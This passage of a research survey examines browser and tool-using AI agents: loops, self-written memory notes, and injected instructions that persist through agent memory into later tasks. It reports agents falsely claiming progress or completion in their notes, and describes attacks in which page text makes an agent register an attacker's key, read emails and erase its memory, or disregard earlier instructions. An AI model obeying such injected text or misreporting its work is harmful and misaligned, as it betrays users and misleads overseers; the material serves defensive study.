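These figures measure how often the flag was raised, not how many runs succeeded because of it. The closest measurement is how success rates changed when the models received a longer record of past actions. At first, neither model received more than the previous five actions. On WebVoyager, success rose from 33 to 37 percent when the directing model received the full list. In a later version with a stronger browsing model, success rose from 45 to 49 percent when the browsing model also received the full list. A longer record makes repetition easier to notice, but it could also have helped in other ways.

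The released Fara-7B works without the directing model or its flags. It was trained on runs in which the flags had prompted a change of approach, and from which the worst loops had been removed.

Software can also detect repeated pages without calling a model. Wang and colleagues reduce each state of a run to a short code, so a repeated code reveals a cycle. They use this after a failed run to find the step where the agent entered the loop. Running the same check during a run could catch cycles of pages that a before-and-after comparison misses.

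### Subgoals and plans made in advance

An agent that detects a loop still has to decide what to do instead, and explicit subgoals are meant to help with that. In the DeepMind system, Gemini 2.5 Pro first divides the task into milestones. At each step it reviews its screenshots and actions, marks which milestones it has reached, and decides which to pursue next. For a request to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the record [1, 1, 0, 0] would mean that the agent has logged in and found the list but has not yet reviewed it or opened the item. If the third entry is still 0 after several actions, the agent has a specific reason to change its approach.

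Gemini completed 32.1 percent of tasks with subgoals and 23.0 percent without them. The share of runs that got stuck fell from 48.41 to 39.87 percent, but the share that ended with a wrong answer or on the wrong page rose from 9.52 to 12.03 percent. Some runs that would have got stuck without subgoals may have ended in one of these errors instead.

The percentages make the drop in stuck runs look more certain than it is. They match 61 of 126 runs without subgoals and 63 of 158 with them, so the two sets probably didn't cover the same tasks. With samples this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. The same model writes the milestones and judges whether it has reached them, so it can mark one as complete too early.

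Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train Gemma 3 12B, so that the model would need less supervision while it worked. A second model learned to estimate progress, P, from earlier runs, and the training reward became

r′ₜ = rₜ + α[P(sₜ₊₁) − P(sₜ)]

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward for completing the task, sₜ is the state at step t, and α sets the size of the bonus. An agent that scrolls down and back up earns no net bonus if the estimate ends where it began. After this training, about 21 percent of runs got stuck, compared with 33 percent for the version trained only on demonstrations, and the success rate rose from 30.9 to 43.0 percent. Wrong endings rose to about 31 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues see this as progress because the agent now reaches an end, but a user may prefer an agent that visibly runs out of steps to one that confidently reports the wrong result.

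A full plan made in advance constrains an agent more than subgoals do, because it fixes the actions themselves. An agent that chooses one step at a time may choose the same action whenever it sees the same page. With a fixed list, the agent moves on to the next action, so it can't repeat a click indefinitely unless the list includes that repetition. But the next action may make no sense if the last one failed. The agent must then give up or make a new plan, and if it writes the same plan again, it will repeat a series of actions instead of a single click.

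*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* compares the two approaches on WebArena, using 794 human solutions as a reference. The step-by-step agent completed 38.41 percent of tasks and followed the human solutions more closely. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures such as choosing the right page element (89 percent). Neither figure measures repetition, and choosing the right elements doesn't guarantee that the whole plan works.

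Guide text suggests a route but lets the agent choose each action. In the audit at 25 steps, GPT-5.5 completed 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it, a net gain of 6 that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). On those 20 tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 without the guide to 8.9 with it, and the number of runs that reached the step limit fell from seven to one. Gan and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than the net gain. But they selected tasks where the run without the guide had failed, and failed runs are often longer, so part of the reduction comes from the selection.

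A wrong or incomplete guide can also keep an agent in the wrong place. When GPT-5.5 had to find the café nearest to a library, an incomplete guide led it to choose one that the map didn't show to be the nearest.

### When repetition is part of the task

A detector that stops every repeated action would also stop useful ones. An agent may need to press a plus button four times to order five kettles, click "Load more" until a list ends, or return to the search results after looking at each product. Reading a long page takes many scrolls in a row, and none completes a subgoal until the agent finds what it needs.

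Checking whether the page changed can separate some of these cases. Clicking the plus button changes the quantity each time, while clicking a dead "Apply" button changes nothing. But the quantity is a single digit on a large screen, so software that ignores small differences to avoid false alarms could miss the change. A rotating advertisement causes the opposite error by making the page look different after a click that did nothing. Fara-7B's training system avoids part of this problem by checking whether the action explains the change.

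How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the software does next. In an invented example, 30 of 100 runs contain a harmful loop and 35 succeed without one. A detector that catches 90 percent of the loops and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other runs would flag 27 looping runs and, on average, 3.5 successful ones. If the software ends every flagged run, it saves steps but completes no additional tasks and loses the 3.5 successes. If it instead prompts the agent to make a new plan, and a third of the flagged looping runs recover, it gains 9 successes, and many of the wrongly flagged runs can carry on.

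Waiting for more repetitions before raising the alarm reduces these errors but uses up steps. Awadallah and colleagues' limit of more than three flagged steps in a row suits selecting training data, where losing a good run does little harm. On a live task, the same limit could interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

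## How memory notes and thought logs affect recovery

An agent that has clicked a button that doesn't work needs a record of the failure, or it may click the same button again. But the agent writes much of that record itself and can get it wrong. If it notes that the click worked, it will read that claim at every later step, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. Memory notes can also preserve goals, such as the user's price limit after the software has trimmed the early pages from the history, or an attacker's request once the agent has written it down as part of the task.

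### A false belief about the shopping cart

The kettle example can show both effects. At step 5 the agent clicks "Add to cart", but a cookie banner covers the button and receives the click. The page changes as the banner closes, and the agent writes "The item is in the cart", although a small counter on the page still shows 0 items. The agent reads about delivery at steps 6 to 8 and opens the cart at step 9.

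| Type of record | Contents when the agent opens the cart | How the agent could notice the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | The page with the counter at 0, the click, and the false sentence, perhaps restated at steps 6, 7 and 8 | By rereading the old page, or from the empty cart |
| Self-written summary | "The kettle is in the cart. Next: pay." | Only from the empty cart |
| Notes checked against the page | "The click closed a banner. The cart is still empty." | It noticed at step 5 and clicked again |

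The full log contains the evidence that the kettle isn't in the cart, but the agent has to look for it among several of its own sentences that assume the kettle is there. Evidence in the log may not be enough for the agent to recover. Chung and colleagues tested an agent that wrote a reflection on the result of every action and was instructed to use these reflections to break out of loops. Once stuck, it still usually retried the same action until it ran out of steps.

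A summary that an agent writes for itself can remove the evidence altogether. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which studies agents with stored memories rather than browser agents, calls this kind of error "summary-drift". In its example, a customer has returned defective headphones and asked about a refund, but the summary records that the customer wants to keep them and get a replacement. The false summary is worded as confidently as a correct one, so the agent may open the wrong support ticket.

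Finding the cart empty should correct the false belief under any design, but an agent can misread that evidence too. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) describes an invented case that also begins with a cookie banner. The user wants wireless headphones for less than $200, and the agent wrongly believes it has added a pair to the cart. When it finds the cart empty, it searches for a new product instead of going back for the original pair, and starts to buy wired headphones for $350.

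If the click on the kettle had worked instead, an agent with no record of it might add a second kettle. Checked notes can cause the same error if the counter updates just after the check. Say the click fails in 10 of 100 runs, and the check catches 9 of those failures but wrongly reports a failure in 5 percent of the other 90 runs. The check then prevents nine false notes of success but creates four or five false notes of failure, each of which could lead the agent to add a second kettle.

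### Notes checked after every action

Gan and colleagues gave the GPT-5.5 agent in their audit a check of this kind, which they call the Memory and Analysis Support Mechanism (MASM). It adds two operations after every browser action. The action analysis compares the page before and after the action, using the web addresses, visible content, screenshots and any error message. The memory update then combines the existing notes with the last five actions and the new analysis. With jₜ for the analysis of action aₜ, and mₜ for the notes, the sequence in the notation used earlier is

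jₜ = analyse(gᵤ, aₜ, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

mₜ = update(mₜ₋₁, last five actions, jₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = (gᵤ, hₜ, mₜ, oₜ₊₁)

In the cart example, the mechanism would work like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | The kettle goes into the cart |
| Observed result | A banner closes and the counter stays at 0 |
| Judgment (yes, partial or no) | No |
| Updated notes | The cart is empty, a banner had covered the button, and the next step is to click again |
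| Next prompt | The task, current page, action history and updated notes |

Gan and colleagues kept the guide text, their written advice on similar tasks, out of the action analysis. The model therefore has to judge what happened on the page instead of repeating what the advice led it to expect. The guide text does go into the memory update, so the model could still write an expected result into its notes.

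The researchers ran Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba, on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite with and without the mechanism. They did not train the model further, and both versions had 25 steps per task. The model completed 31 tasks (18.8 percent) with the mechanism and 23 (13.9 percent) without it.

The gain of eight tasks is uncertain because the model attempted each task only once per version. If eight tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain. But if 34 tasks changed, as many as when GPT-5.5 received guide text, 21 gains and 13 losses would give a p-value of about 0.23. The Qwen scores also come from the automatic evaluator alone, and the successes it misses could hide or create a difference of this size.

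All four GPT-5.5 set-ups included the mechanism, so its effect on the stronger model is unknown. The mechanism also requires up to 50 additional operations in a 25-step run.

GPT-5.5 sometimes claimed success in its notes when the page did not show it. In 18 of the 102 failed runs, it put its progress at 80 percent or more, including seven in which it claimed to have finished. The true number may be higher, because the notes contained a usable progress estimate for only 91 of the 165 tasks. Some of the claims came from runs in which it had left out a click, not saved a form or not given a final answer.

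In one task, the user wanted a sales report for February. GPT-5.5 entered the right dates, noted substantial progress and stopped without running the report. Checking each action can't easily catch this error, because both dates were entered as intended and the mechanism had no action to analyse for the skipped step. Catching it requires checking the whole task against the page before the agent stops.

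*AMBER* (2026), which describes a way to train web agents that keep written memory, has stricter rules for the notes. The agent must label an action as attempted or unverified until it sees the result, and replace any claim that a later page contradicts. After clicking on the kettle, it should therefore write only that it tried to add the item. The rules also treat instructions about the next step as bad notes, whereas Gan and colleagues' agent records them. Leaving out next steps might give an injected goal one less place to persist, though an agent could still record the goal as a fact about the task.

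### How earlier errors affect later steps

The best-controlled evidence on whether models recover from their own errors comes from simple text tasks without a browser. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. The model's input contained a list of common words, each with a number between -99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total:

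Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + value of the word at turn t

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

Some of the later errors could come from the long input and others from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the newest addition, so a model lost no marks for carrying an old error forward. For example, if the history gave the total as 57 instead of 47 and the next number was 5, an answer of 62 counted as correct.

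Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop "self-conditioning". Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were not less affected by errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but became less accurate when it contained mistakes.

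Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every past answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the earlier words were still in the input, so the models could have recomputed the total from them. A browser agent may not be able to do this once the software has dropped the page that showed the counter at 0. Reasoning also protects less dependably against injected instructions, since it made some models in Jia and colleagues' tests comply more often.

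Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking versions of Qwen3 barely improved, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Limiting the history to the most recent turns worked better for Gemma 3 12B. However, a short history suits a running total because the model needs only the latest value, whereas a shopping task may depend on a price limit from the first step.

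Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 33 percent of the failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled it. In one run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimate is rough because it comes from reading descriptions of repeated mistakes, which can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

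A false belief about a cart is more specific than a general rise in errors, because one wrong claim has to survive unchanged. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested whether a wrong claim survives by having Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a long series of records and write a running count. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers and let the run continue to step 200.

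In all 20 runs, the model's count was still off by 10 when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, the software put the last correct number before every new record, and the model returned to the right count within two steps each time. The model may have had no reason to reject the false number, because its instructions were to keep counting from where it was.

Serval then made the count harder to keep by inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the software added one of the following to that text:

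| Addition to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |
| The correct number before every record | 0 |
| The correct number once, after the first error | 15 |

The neutral text rules out added length as the reason the repeated reminder worked. Giving the correct number only once was much less reliable than repeating it. Of the 15 runs that received it once, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later relapsed, and five never recovered. One recovered only briefly, and the last had too few steps left to judge.

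The software in these tests always had the correct count. In a browser, the closest equivalent would be code that reads the number of items directly from the cart. An agent's own notes can't replace this code because they may contain the error that needs correcting.

Extra text can also help one part of a task while damaging another. When Serval listed the codes the model had already seen, the model made about 77 percent fewer errors in recognising repeats on one of the two test machines, but its count failed in all 20 runs. A list of visited pages might help a browser agent detect a loop but make it lose track of something else. Serval tested only one small model on this question, and a browser agent must track more varied information than a number that goes up by one.

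### A summary before each step

Chung and colleagues tried to help agents find the relevant part of a long history with a method they call "implicit RAG". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant text and adds it to a model's input. In implicit RAG, the agent's own model finds the relevant text. Before choosing an action, the model gets a separate request to summarize whatever in the history bears on the current task, and the software adds that summary to the model's input.

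When Chung and colleagues tested the method with unrelated tasks, it raised the success rates of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at the longest history, 150,000 tokens. They describe the gains as modest, and overall success stayed low.

In one pair of runs, the agent without a summary tried to continue an unrelated task and got stuck in a loop. With a summary, it found where it had left off and completed the user's task. In a few other runs, though, the agent ignored a correct summary.

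The method also uses a lot of compute, because the model reads the long history once to write the summary and again to act. The full history stays in the input, so the summary doesn't remove false claims or injected text, and it may repeat them closer to where the model chooses its action. The comparison lacked a control like Serval's neutral text, which would help show whether the agents benefited from the content of the summary or just from the extra step.

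### Reading the page less often

In June 2026, Gaur and Lane proposed signal-driven observation, which would limit how much page content enters the history. They argue that most agents reread the whole page after every action even when nothing has changed, and that the accumulated text contributes to loops and lost goals.

In this design, a separate model call reads the full page and passes on only the elements relevant to the task, such as a search box or an "Add to cart" button. The main model plans several actions from this short list. Software then carries them out without another model call until it detects a new web address, a newly visible menu or dialog, a failed action, or a change the agent didn't cause. Any of these triggers a new reading of the page.

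In the headphones example, the short list would flag the cookie banner as blocking the button. The agent would close the banner, click "Add to cart" and receive confirmation that the cart contains one item. Gaur and Lane count 12 actions and 6 readings of the page for the whole purchase, but the example is invented, and they have not built or tested the system.

The design could also leave the agent with a false belief. If the shop's software ignores a click without reporting an error, none of the four signals appears. The agent continues with its plan, and its action history lists the click as if it had worked. Gaur and Lane acknowledge the same weakness for wrong choices that leave the page's structure unchanged, such as selecting "Software" instead of "Hardware" in a form. The short list may also omit something the main model needs, and a price can change without triggering a new reading.

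According to Gaur and Lane, FocusAgent (2025) used a small model to select relevant lines from each page, which cut page text by more than half and made prompt injections succeed less often. However, they also cite a 2026 study that found short page descriptions better for weaker models and full page code better for stronger models given time to reason. Less page text should mean fewer injected instructions in the history, but an instruction that seems relevant to the task could still be selected and then make up a larger share of what the main model reads.

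### An injected goal in the agent's own words

Serval's results suggest that an agent may keep trusting injected text once it has restated it in its own reasoning, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with the false policy notice in the TRAP tests. But Serval's results involve a wrong number in a counting task, and a model might reconsider an instruction more readily than a number.

No known study of browser agents has removed only the agent's thoughts or notes after an injection and then let the run continue. Some tracing methods for tool-calling agents remove or replace parts of the input to see whether a harmful action still occurs. These methods are meant to find where an attack came from, and they don't compare whether an injected goal persists through the agent's notes or through the page.

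*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a WebShop experiment that comes close to the method needed to test how notes affect recovery. A model condensed 128 successful shopping runs into a memory file of eight written procedures. The researchers then removed one procedure, left everything else unchanged and tested the agent again. The file contained no injection and carried over between tasks, but the same approach would work on notes from a single run.

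To test persistence, researchers could pause a run after the agent has left the attacker's page and continue it several times from the same point. Each continuation would keep the same current page but change the notes, the thought log or the old page in the history. Testing each change alone could be misleading, as these invented rates of completing an injected goal show:

| | Notes unchanged | Injected goal removed from the notes |
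|---|---|---|
| Attacker's page still in the history | 70% | 68% |
| Attacker's page removed from the history | 65% | 20% |

Either the notes or the page in the history is enough to keep the hijack going. Removing the goal from the notes alone lowers the rate by only 2 percentage points. Once the page has left the history, as it would after ordinary truncation, the rate is 65 percent with the goal in the notes and 20 percent without it.

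Deleting thoughts can also change a model's general behavior. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped writing out their reasoning. A better test would replace each thought about the injected goal with a neutral one of the same length, so that the agent still has examples of its own reasoning to follow.

### Tracing an injection through recorded reasoning

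A thought log that helps an injected goal persist can also help investigators find out where the goal came from. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts from a suspicious action, such as deleting a file, and works backwards to the text that caused it. They tested it on tool-calling agents, not browser agents.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. An injected instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read emails, check the GitHub account and clear its own working memory. The agent continues the upload between these actions, and someone later notices that its memory is gone.

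Data passed between actions can't fully explain this attack, because reading the emails and clearing the memory required no input from earlier actions. AgentTracer uses the agent's written reasoning to find the missing links. For each action, a language model identifies which earlier text the agent relied on, what the agent meant to do and what result it expected. The system keeps a link only if it matches an action that the agent completed.

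AgentTracer then compares each action with what the user's request allows. It checks the type of action, the target and any conditions, such as a permitted recipient or amount. It traces the unauthorised steps back from the suspicious action to the earliest one. If that step leads to outside content, the system reports the content as the source of the injection and gives the log line where it first appeared.

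Yao and colleagues hid successful attacks among the records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Across 600 attacks, AgentTracer identified the exact line where the injection entered 94 percent of the time on average. In a separate test on 100 attacks, the researchers replaced links based on reasoning with links based only on the order of actions.

| Measure | With recorded reasoning | With order alone |
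|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 98% | 78% |
| Exact injection point found | 91% | 74% |
| Attacker's actions recovered | 90% | 59% |
| Recovered actions that belonged to the attack | 89% | 81% |

Without the reasoning, AgentTracer still found the injection point in nearly three quarters of cases, but it missed about 40 percent of the attacker's actions. An investigator might then find the cleared memory but overlook the access key that still lets the attacker in.

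The method depends on the agent writing down its reasons. In the TRAP tests, GPT-5 clicked an injected button without recording any reasoning, so a similar run would leave AgentTracer with only the actions. Written reasoning can also be wrong about why an agent acted. Matching it to completed actions confirms that the agent did what it described, but not that the stated reason was the real one.

AgentTracer also needs a log that the attacker can't change. In the GitHub example, the agent cleared its own working memory, but the investigators had a separate record. If the agent's notes had been the only record, the attack would have erased most of the evidence. Because a separate log can keep text that the agent no longer reads, developers could remove a false belief or an injected goal from the agent's input and still trace it.

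## Instructions stored in memory and followed in later tasks

Long-term memory, such as records of past tasks or the user's preferences, remains after a task ends, so it can carry an instruction from a web page into a later task unrelated to that page.

Suppose an agent shopping for a kettle reads a review that contains a harmless instruction to give all prices in Swedish kronor. The agent buys the kettle, and its software saves a record of the task that includes the instruction. A week later, the user asks what a desk lamp costs on another site, and the agent answers in kronor. The user has no reason to connect the answer with the kettle review.

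### Four stages between a page and a later task

Four things have to happen before the lamp's price appears in kronor. The software has to write the instruction to memory, and the memory has to retain it through any later rewriting or deletion. The software then has to retrieve it during the later task, and the agent has to act on it. The chance that the agent follows the instruction in a given later task is the product of four rates:

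P(followed) = P(written) × P(retained | written) × P(retrieved | retained) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Invented rates show how quickly the product falls.

| Stage | Rate at this stage | Runs left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 90% | 90 |
| Retained | 80% | 72 |
| Retrieved | 50% | 36 |
| Acted on | 25% | 9 |

A study that reported only the 90 percent at the first stage would overstate the harm in this task tenfold.

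The 9 percent can also mislead, because the agent could follow a retained instruction in any later task. In the 72 runs that retain it, the agent has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.25) of following it in each new task. If those chances were independent, the agent would follow the instruction at least once in ten tasks in about 74 percent of the 72 runs, or 53 of the original 100.

### What agents write to memory

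In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured whether assistants stored planted instructions in memory separately from whether those instructions affected later tasks. They ran their benchmark, MPBench, which has 3,240 test cases, on OpenClaw and HERMES, two general-purpose assistants that handle files, email and web content. Both used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The assistants received web content as labelled text and didn't browse, so these are not results for browser agents. After each task, a language model checked whether the memory contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. On average across the types of attack, OpenClaw had stored it in 34 percent of cases and HERMES in 67 percent.

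Dash and colleagues identify four ways injected text can enter an agent's memory. The text may explicitly ask the agent to save something, or the agent may save it under a standing policy to save useful information. The software may include the text when summarizing a long history, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that contains it.

Only the first route needs text that looks like an instruction. An assistant with a vague policy on what to save can store a false statement presented as an ordinary fact. The two assistants differed most on these statements, which OpenClaw stored in 8 percent of cases and HERMES in 65 percent. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to HERMES's looser rules about what to save.

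The format of the source also matters. In September 2026, Huang, Zhang and Jia's *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. It calls these "harness-based" agents, after the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and sessions. The user asked the agent to answer a quiz question in a document that also contained a rule to remember. The 360 documents came in three formats.

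| Format | Rule stored by OpenClaw | Rule stored by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| PDF | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| Image | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the agent's task directly, while PDFs and images usually come through a tool, whose output the agent is more likely to distrust. A browser agent receives web pages as observations rather than as part of the user's message. If the suggestion is right, the plain-text rates would overstate how often such an agent stores an instruction from a page.

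### Raw histories and model-written summaries

Suppose a stranger's review contains an instruction to show prices in kronor. A raw task history preserves page text word for word, including the instruction. A summary may omit the instruction, or it may record that the user prefers prices in kronor without noting that this came from the review.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) compared five memory systems. The researchers joined tasks from AgentDojo into 155 series of up to 60 tasks each. The agents call tools and have no browser. Each task starts with an empty context apart from what the memory system returns, so an instruction can affect later tasks only through memory. The researchers planted one instruction in a tool's output during the first task, then ran the rest of the series.

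The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 series that stay within one area, such as banking. The rates are consistent with 186 runs for each memory system, or two per series.

| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Instruction written | Retrieved, of later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, of later tasks | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
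| A-MEM | Notes that can hold much of the session's text | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | Extracted facts with the original episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | A fixed core summary and search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | Short facts about how things are related | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

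The retrieval column combines the first three stages because it covers all later tasks, including those in runs that never stored the instruction. For A-MEM, the agent acted on the instruction in 21 percent of later tasks (0.898 × 0.234).

Mem0 and Graphiti stopped the instruction at different stages. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and it failed to store the instruction in about 40% of runs. Graphiti nearly always stored it, because it keeps the whole session, but its search returns only short facts. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the instruction word for word, but the returned facts omitted it.

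A-MEM and Memora can put original session text back into the agent's input, and both retrieved the instruction in more than 85 percent of later tasks. This is consistent with raw text being riskier than extracted facts, but the systems also differ in how they search and how much they return. A controlled test would store the same sessions as raw text and as extracted facts, and use the same search method for both.

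Summarising can also make an instruction last longer. Letta includes its core summary in every task, whether or not a search finds it relevant. With Letta, the agent acted on the instruction in 15.3 percent of later tasks, and these were concentrated in only 16.7 percent of runs. With A-MEM, the affected tasks were spread over nearly half of all runs.

In longer series that mixed several areas of work, the agent with Letta kept acting on the instruction about 15 percent of the time, even more than 30 tasks later. With the other four systems, it did so less often as more tasks passed.

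These tests began with empty memories, which makes a planted instruction easy to retrieve. Yang and colleagues therefore loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations into memory before the mixed series began. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 percent, and the agent never acted on the instruction. With Memora, the agent acted on it in 5 percent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 percent of 124 runs. A user whose agent has a well-filled memory might see nothing unusual in most tasks and still be affected eventually.

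If the agent follows a stored instruction in a later task, the record of that task may also contain a copy of the instruction. In about 40 percent of the later tasks in which A-MEM returned the instruction, the returned text included at least one of these copies, and in 8 percent it included only copies. Deleting the memory entry that came from the original page would therefore not always remove the instruction.

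### From retrieval to action

GPT-5.6 Luna acted on 14 to 24 percent of the instructions it retrieved from memory, compared with 21 to 25 percent in the task where they first appeared. The agent was therefore no more likely to follow an instruction from memory than one it had just read, at least when the wording was unrefined.

When another model revised the instruction using feedback from trial runs, the agent acted on it more often with every memory system. With Letta, the rate at which the agent acted on the instruction once it was retrieved rose from 24 to 64 percent, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65 to 72 percent. Results also depended on the model used. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the revised instruction in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 percent of them.

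Dash and colleagues tested whether stored instructions affected later tasks by starting a new session with a related request. OpenClaw followed the stored instruction in 17 percent of these cases, and HERMES did so in 65 percent. Multiplying the write rate by the follow rate for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. The two assistants look much more alike on write rates alone, which were 34 percent for OpenClaw and 67 percent for HERMES.

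HERMES copies its memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent use its memory also make that memory easier to poison.

Huang and colleagues found much larger effects in new sessions, where OpenClaw followed the stored rule 55.5 percent of the time and Claude Code 81.7 percent. Claude Code stored the rule for only 66.9 percent of documents, so the later tests must have started with the rule already in memory. Multiplying these results by each agent's storage rate gives overall rates of about 41 percent for OpenClaw and 55 percent for Claude Code.

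OpenClaw's two later rates, 17 and 55.5 percent, came from different models and different follow-up requests. Huang and colleagues wrote each request to meet the rule's condition exactly. For example, they paired a rule about calendar events with a request to create an event. The requests in MPBench were related only by topic, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

Agents may also follow a stored rule less often after doing other tasks. Huang and colleagues tested both agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving them up to five harmless quiz tasks before the follow-up request. They report no consistent decrease, because the rates rose and fell between the first task and the last. But after five tasks, the rate was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and follow-up task, by an average of 14 percentage points. Claude Code's rate on forms fell from 87 to 50 percent, and OpenClaw's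 on email fell from 37 to 10 percent. The rates for calendar rules barely fell in either agent.

Other tests added a reminder before and after the user's request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests, the reminder reduced how often Claude Code stored a rule it read in a PDF, from 83 to 7 percent. For rules in plain text, the rate fell only from 97 to 84 percent. Once the rule was in memory, Claude Code followed it 96.7 percent of the time with or without the reminder.

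In the WebTrap tests on web tasks, the pattern with reminders was the opposite. Most hijacks still began but then lapsed. This may be because the injected text in WebTrap came from a page, whereas a stored rule may look like something the user has already approved. Neither study tested this explanation.

### A poisoned history in a browser agent

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first test of this kind on browser agents, using an attack it introduced called eTAMP. During a first task, the agent reads an injected instruction on one website, and the software saves the raw history. That history is part of the agent's input in a second task on a different website, where the instruction applies.

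A developer might restrict an agent to the site that its current task requires, so that a shop's page can't make it post on a forum. Zou and colleagues argue that the attack would get around such restrictions because the second task gives the agent permission to use the forum, although they didn't test any.

The experiment used about 280 pairs of tasks on the self-hosted shop, forum and classified-advertisement sites of WebArena and VisualWebArena. The attacker's goal took a single action, opening a web address that would add a product to the basket or post a favourable review. The attack counted as successful if the agent opened that address at any step of the second task.

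The stored instruction came in three types. One was a plain command to disregard earlier instructions, and another was disguised as an urgent system message. Both applied whenever the agent was about to act on the target site. The third applied only if the agent was having difficulty, such as when its clicks had no effect.

Zou and colleagues ran the third type with both a normal browser and a deliberately faulty one that dropped 40 percent of clicks, reversed every scroll and garbled all typed text by swapping letters. The agent didn't know about these faults. The researchers raised its step budget from 15 to 37 so that it still had a fair chance of finishing.

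| Model | Plain type | Posing as a system message | Conditional on difficulty, normal browser | Conditional on difficulty, faulty browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

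With about 280 pairs, the margin of error for the 32.5 percent is roughly plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain GPT-5-mini's rise. Its rate was about nine times as high with the faulty browser as with the normal one. Zou and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, which is correct if they mean the rate rose by eight times its original value. The small changes for the last two models could easily be due to chance.

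In the free-browsing tests, agents followed the instruction too early, during the first task, in at most two of about 280 runs, so a user watching that task would almost never have seen anything wrong.

These rates mainly cover the last of the four stages. In the main tests, the researchers put the instruction into the stored history themselves, then inserted that history directly into the agent's input, so there was no search system that might miss it. They paired tasks on similar subjects, assuming that a real system would retrieve the first task's history when the user requested the second.

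When the agents browsed freely in the first task, 59 to 78 percent of runs picked up the injected text, depending on the model and the type of instruction. Among those runs, the success rates were close to those in the main tests. As a hypothetical example, if 70 percent of first tasks picked up the text and the software retrieved half of those histories, GPT-5-mini's success rate would fall from 32.5 percent to about 11 percent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.325).

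Some agents may resist such an instruction only because they overlook it in a long history. Zou and colleagues checked this by describing the planted text to five models and asking them to find it. GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models found it at least 98.9 percent of the time, so poor recall doesn't explain the Qwen models' resistance. GPT-OSS-120B found it only 6.7 percent of the time, yet it had followed the same type of instruction in 14.5 percent of runs, so the test must understate how often that model can use the planted text. Empty responses, which the researchers mention as a problem, may be the reason.

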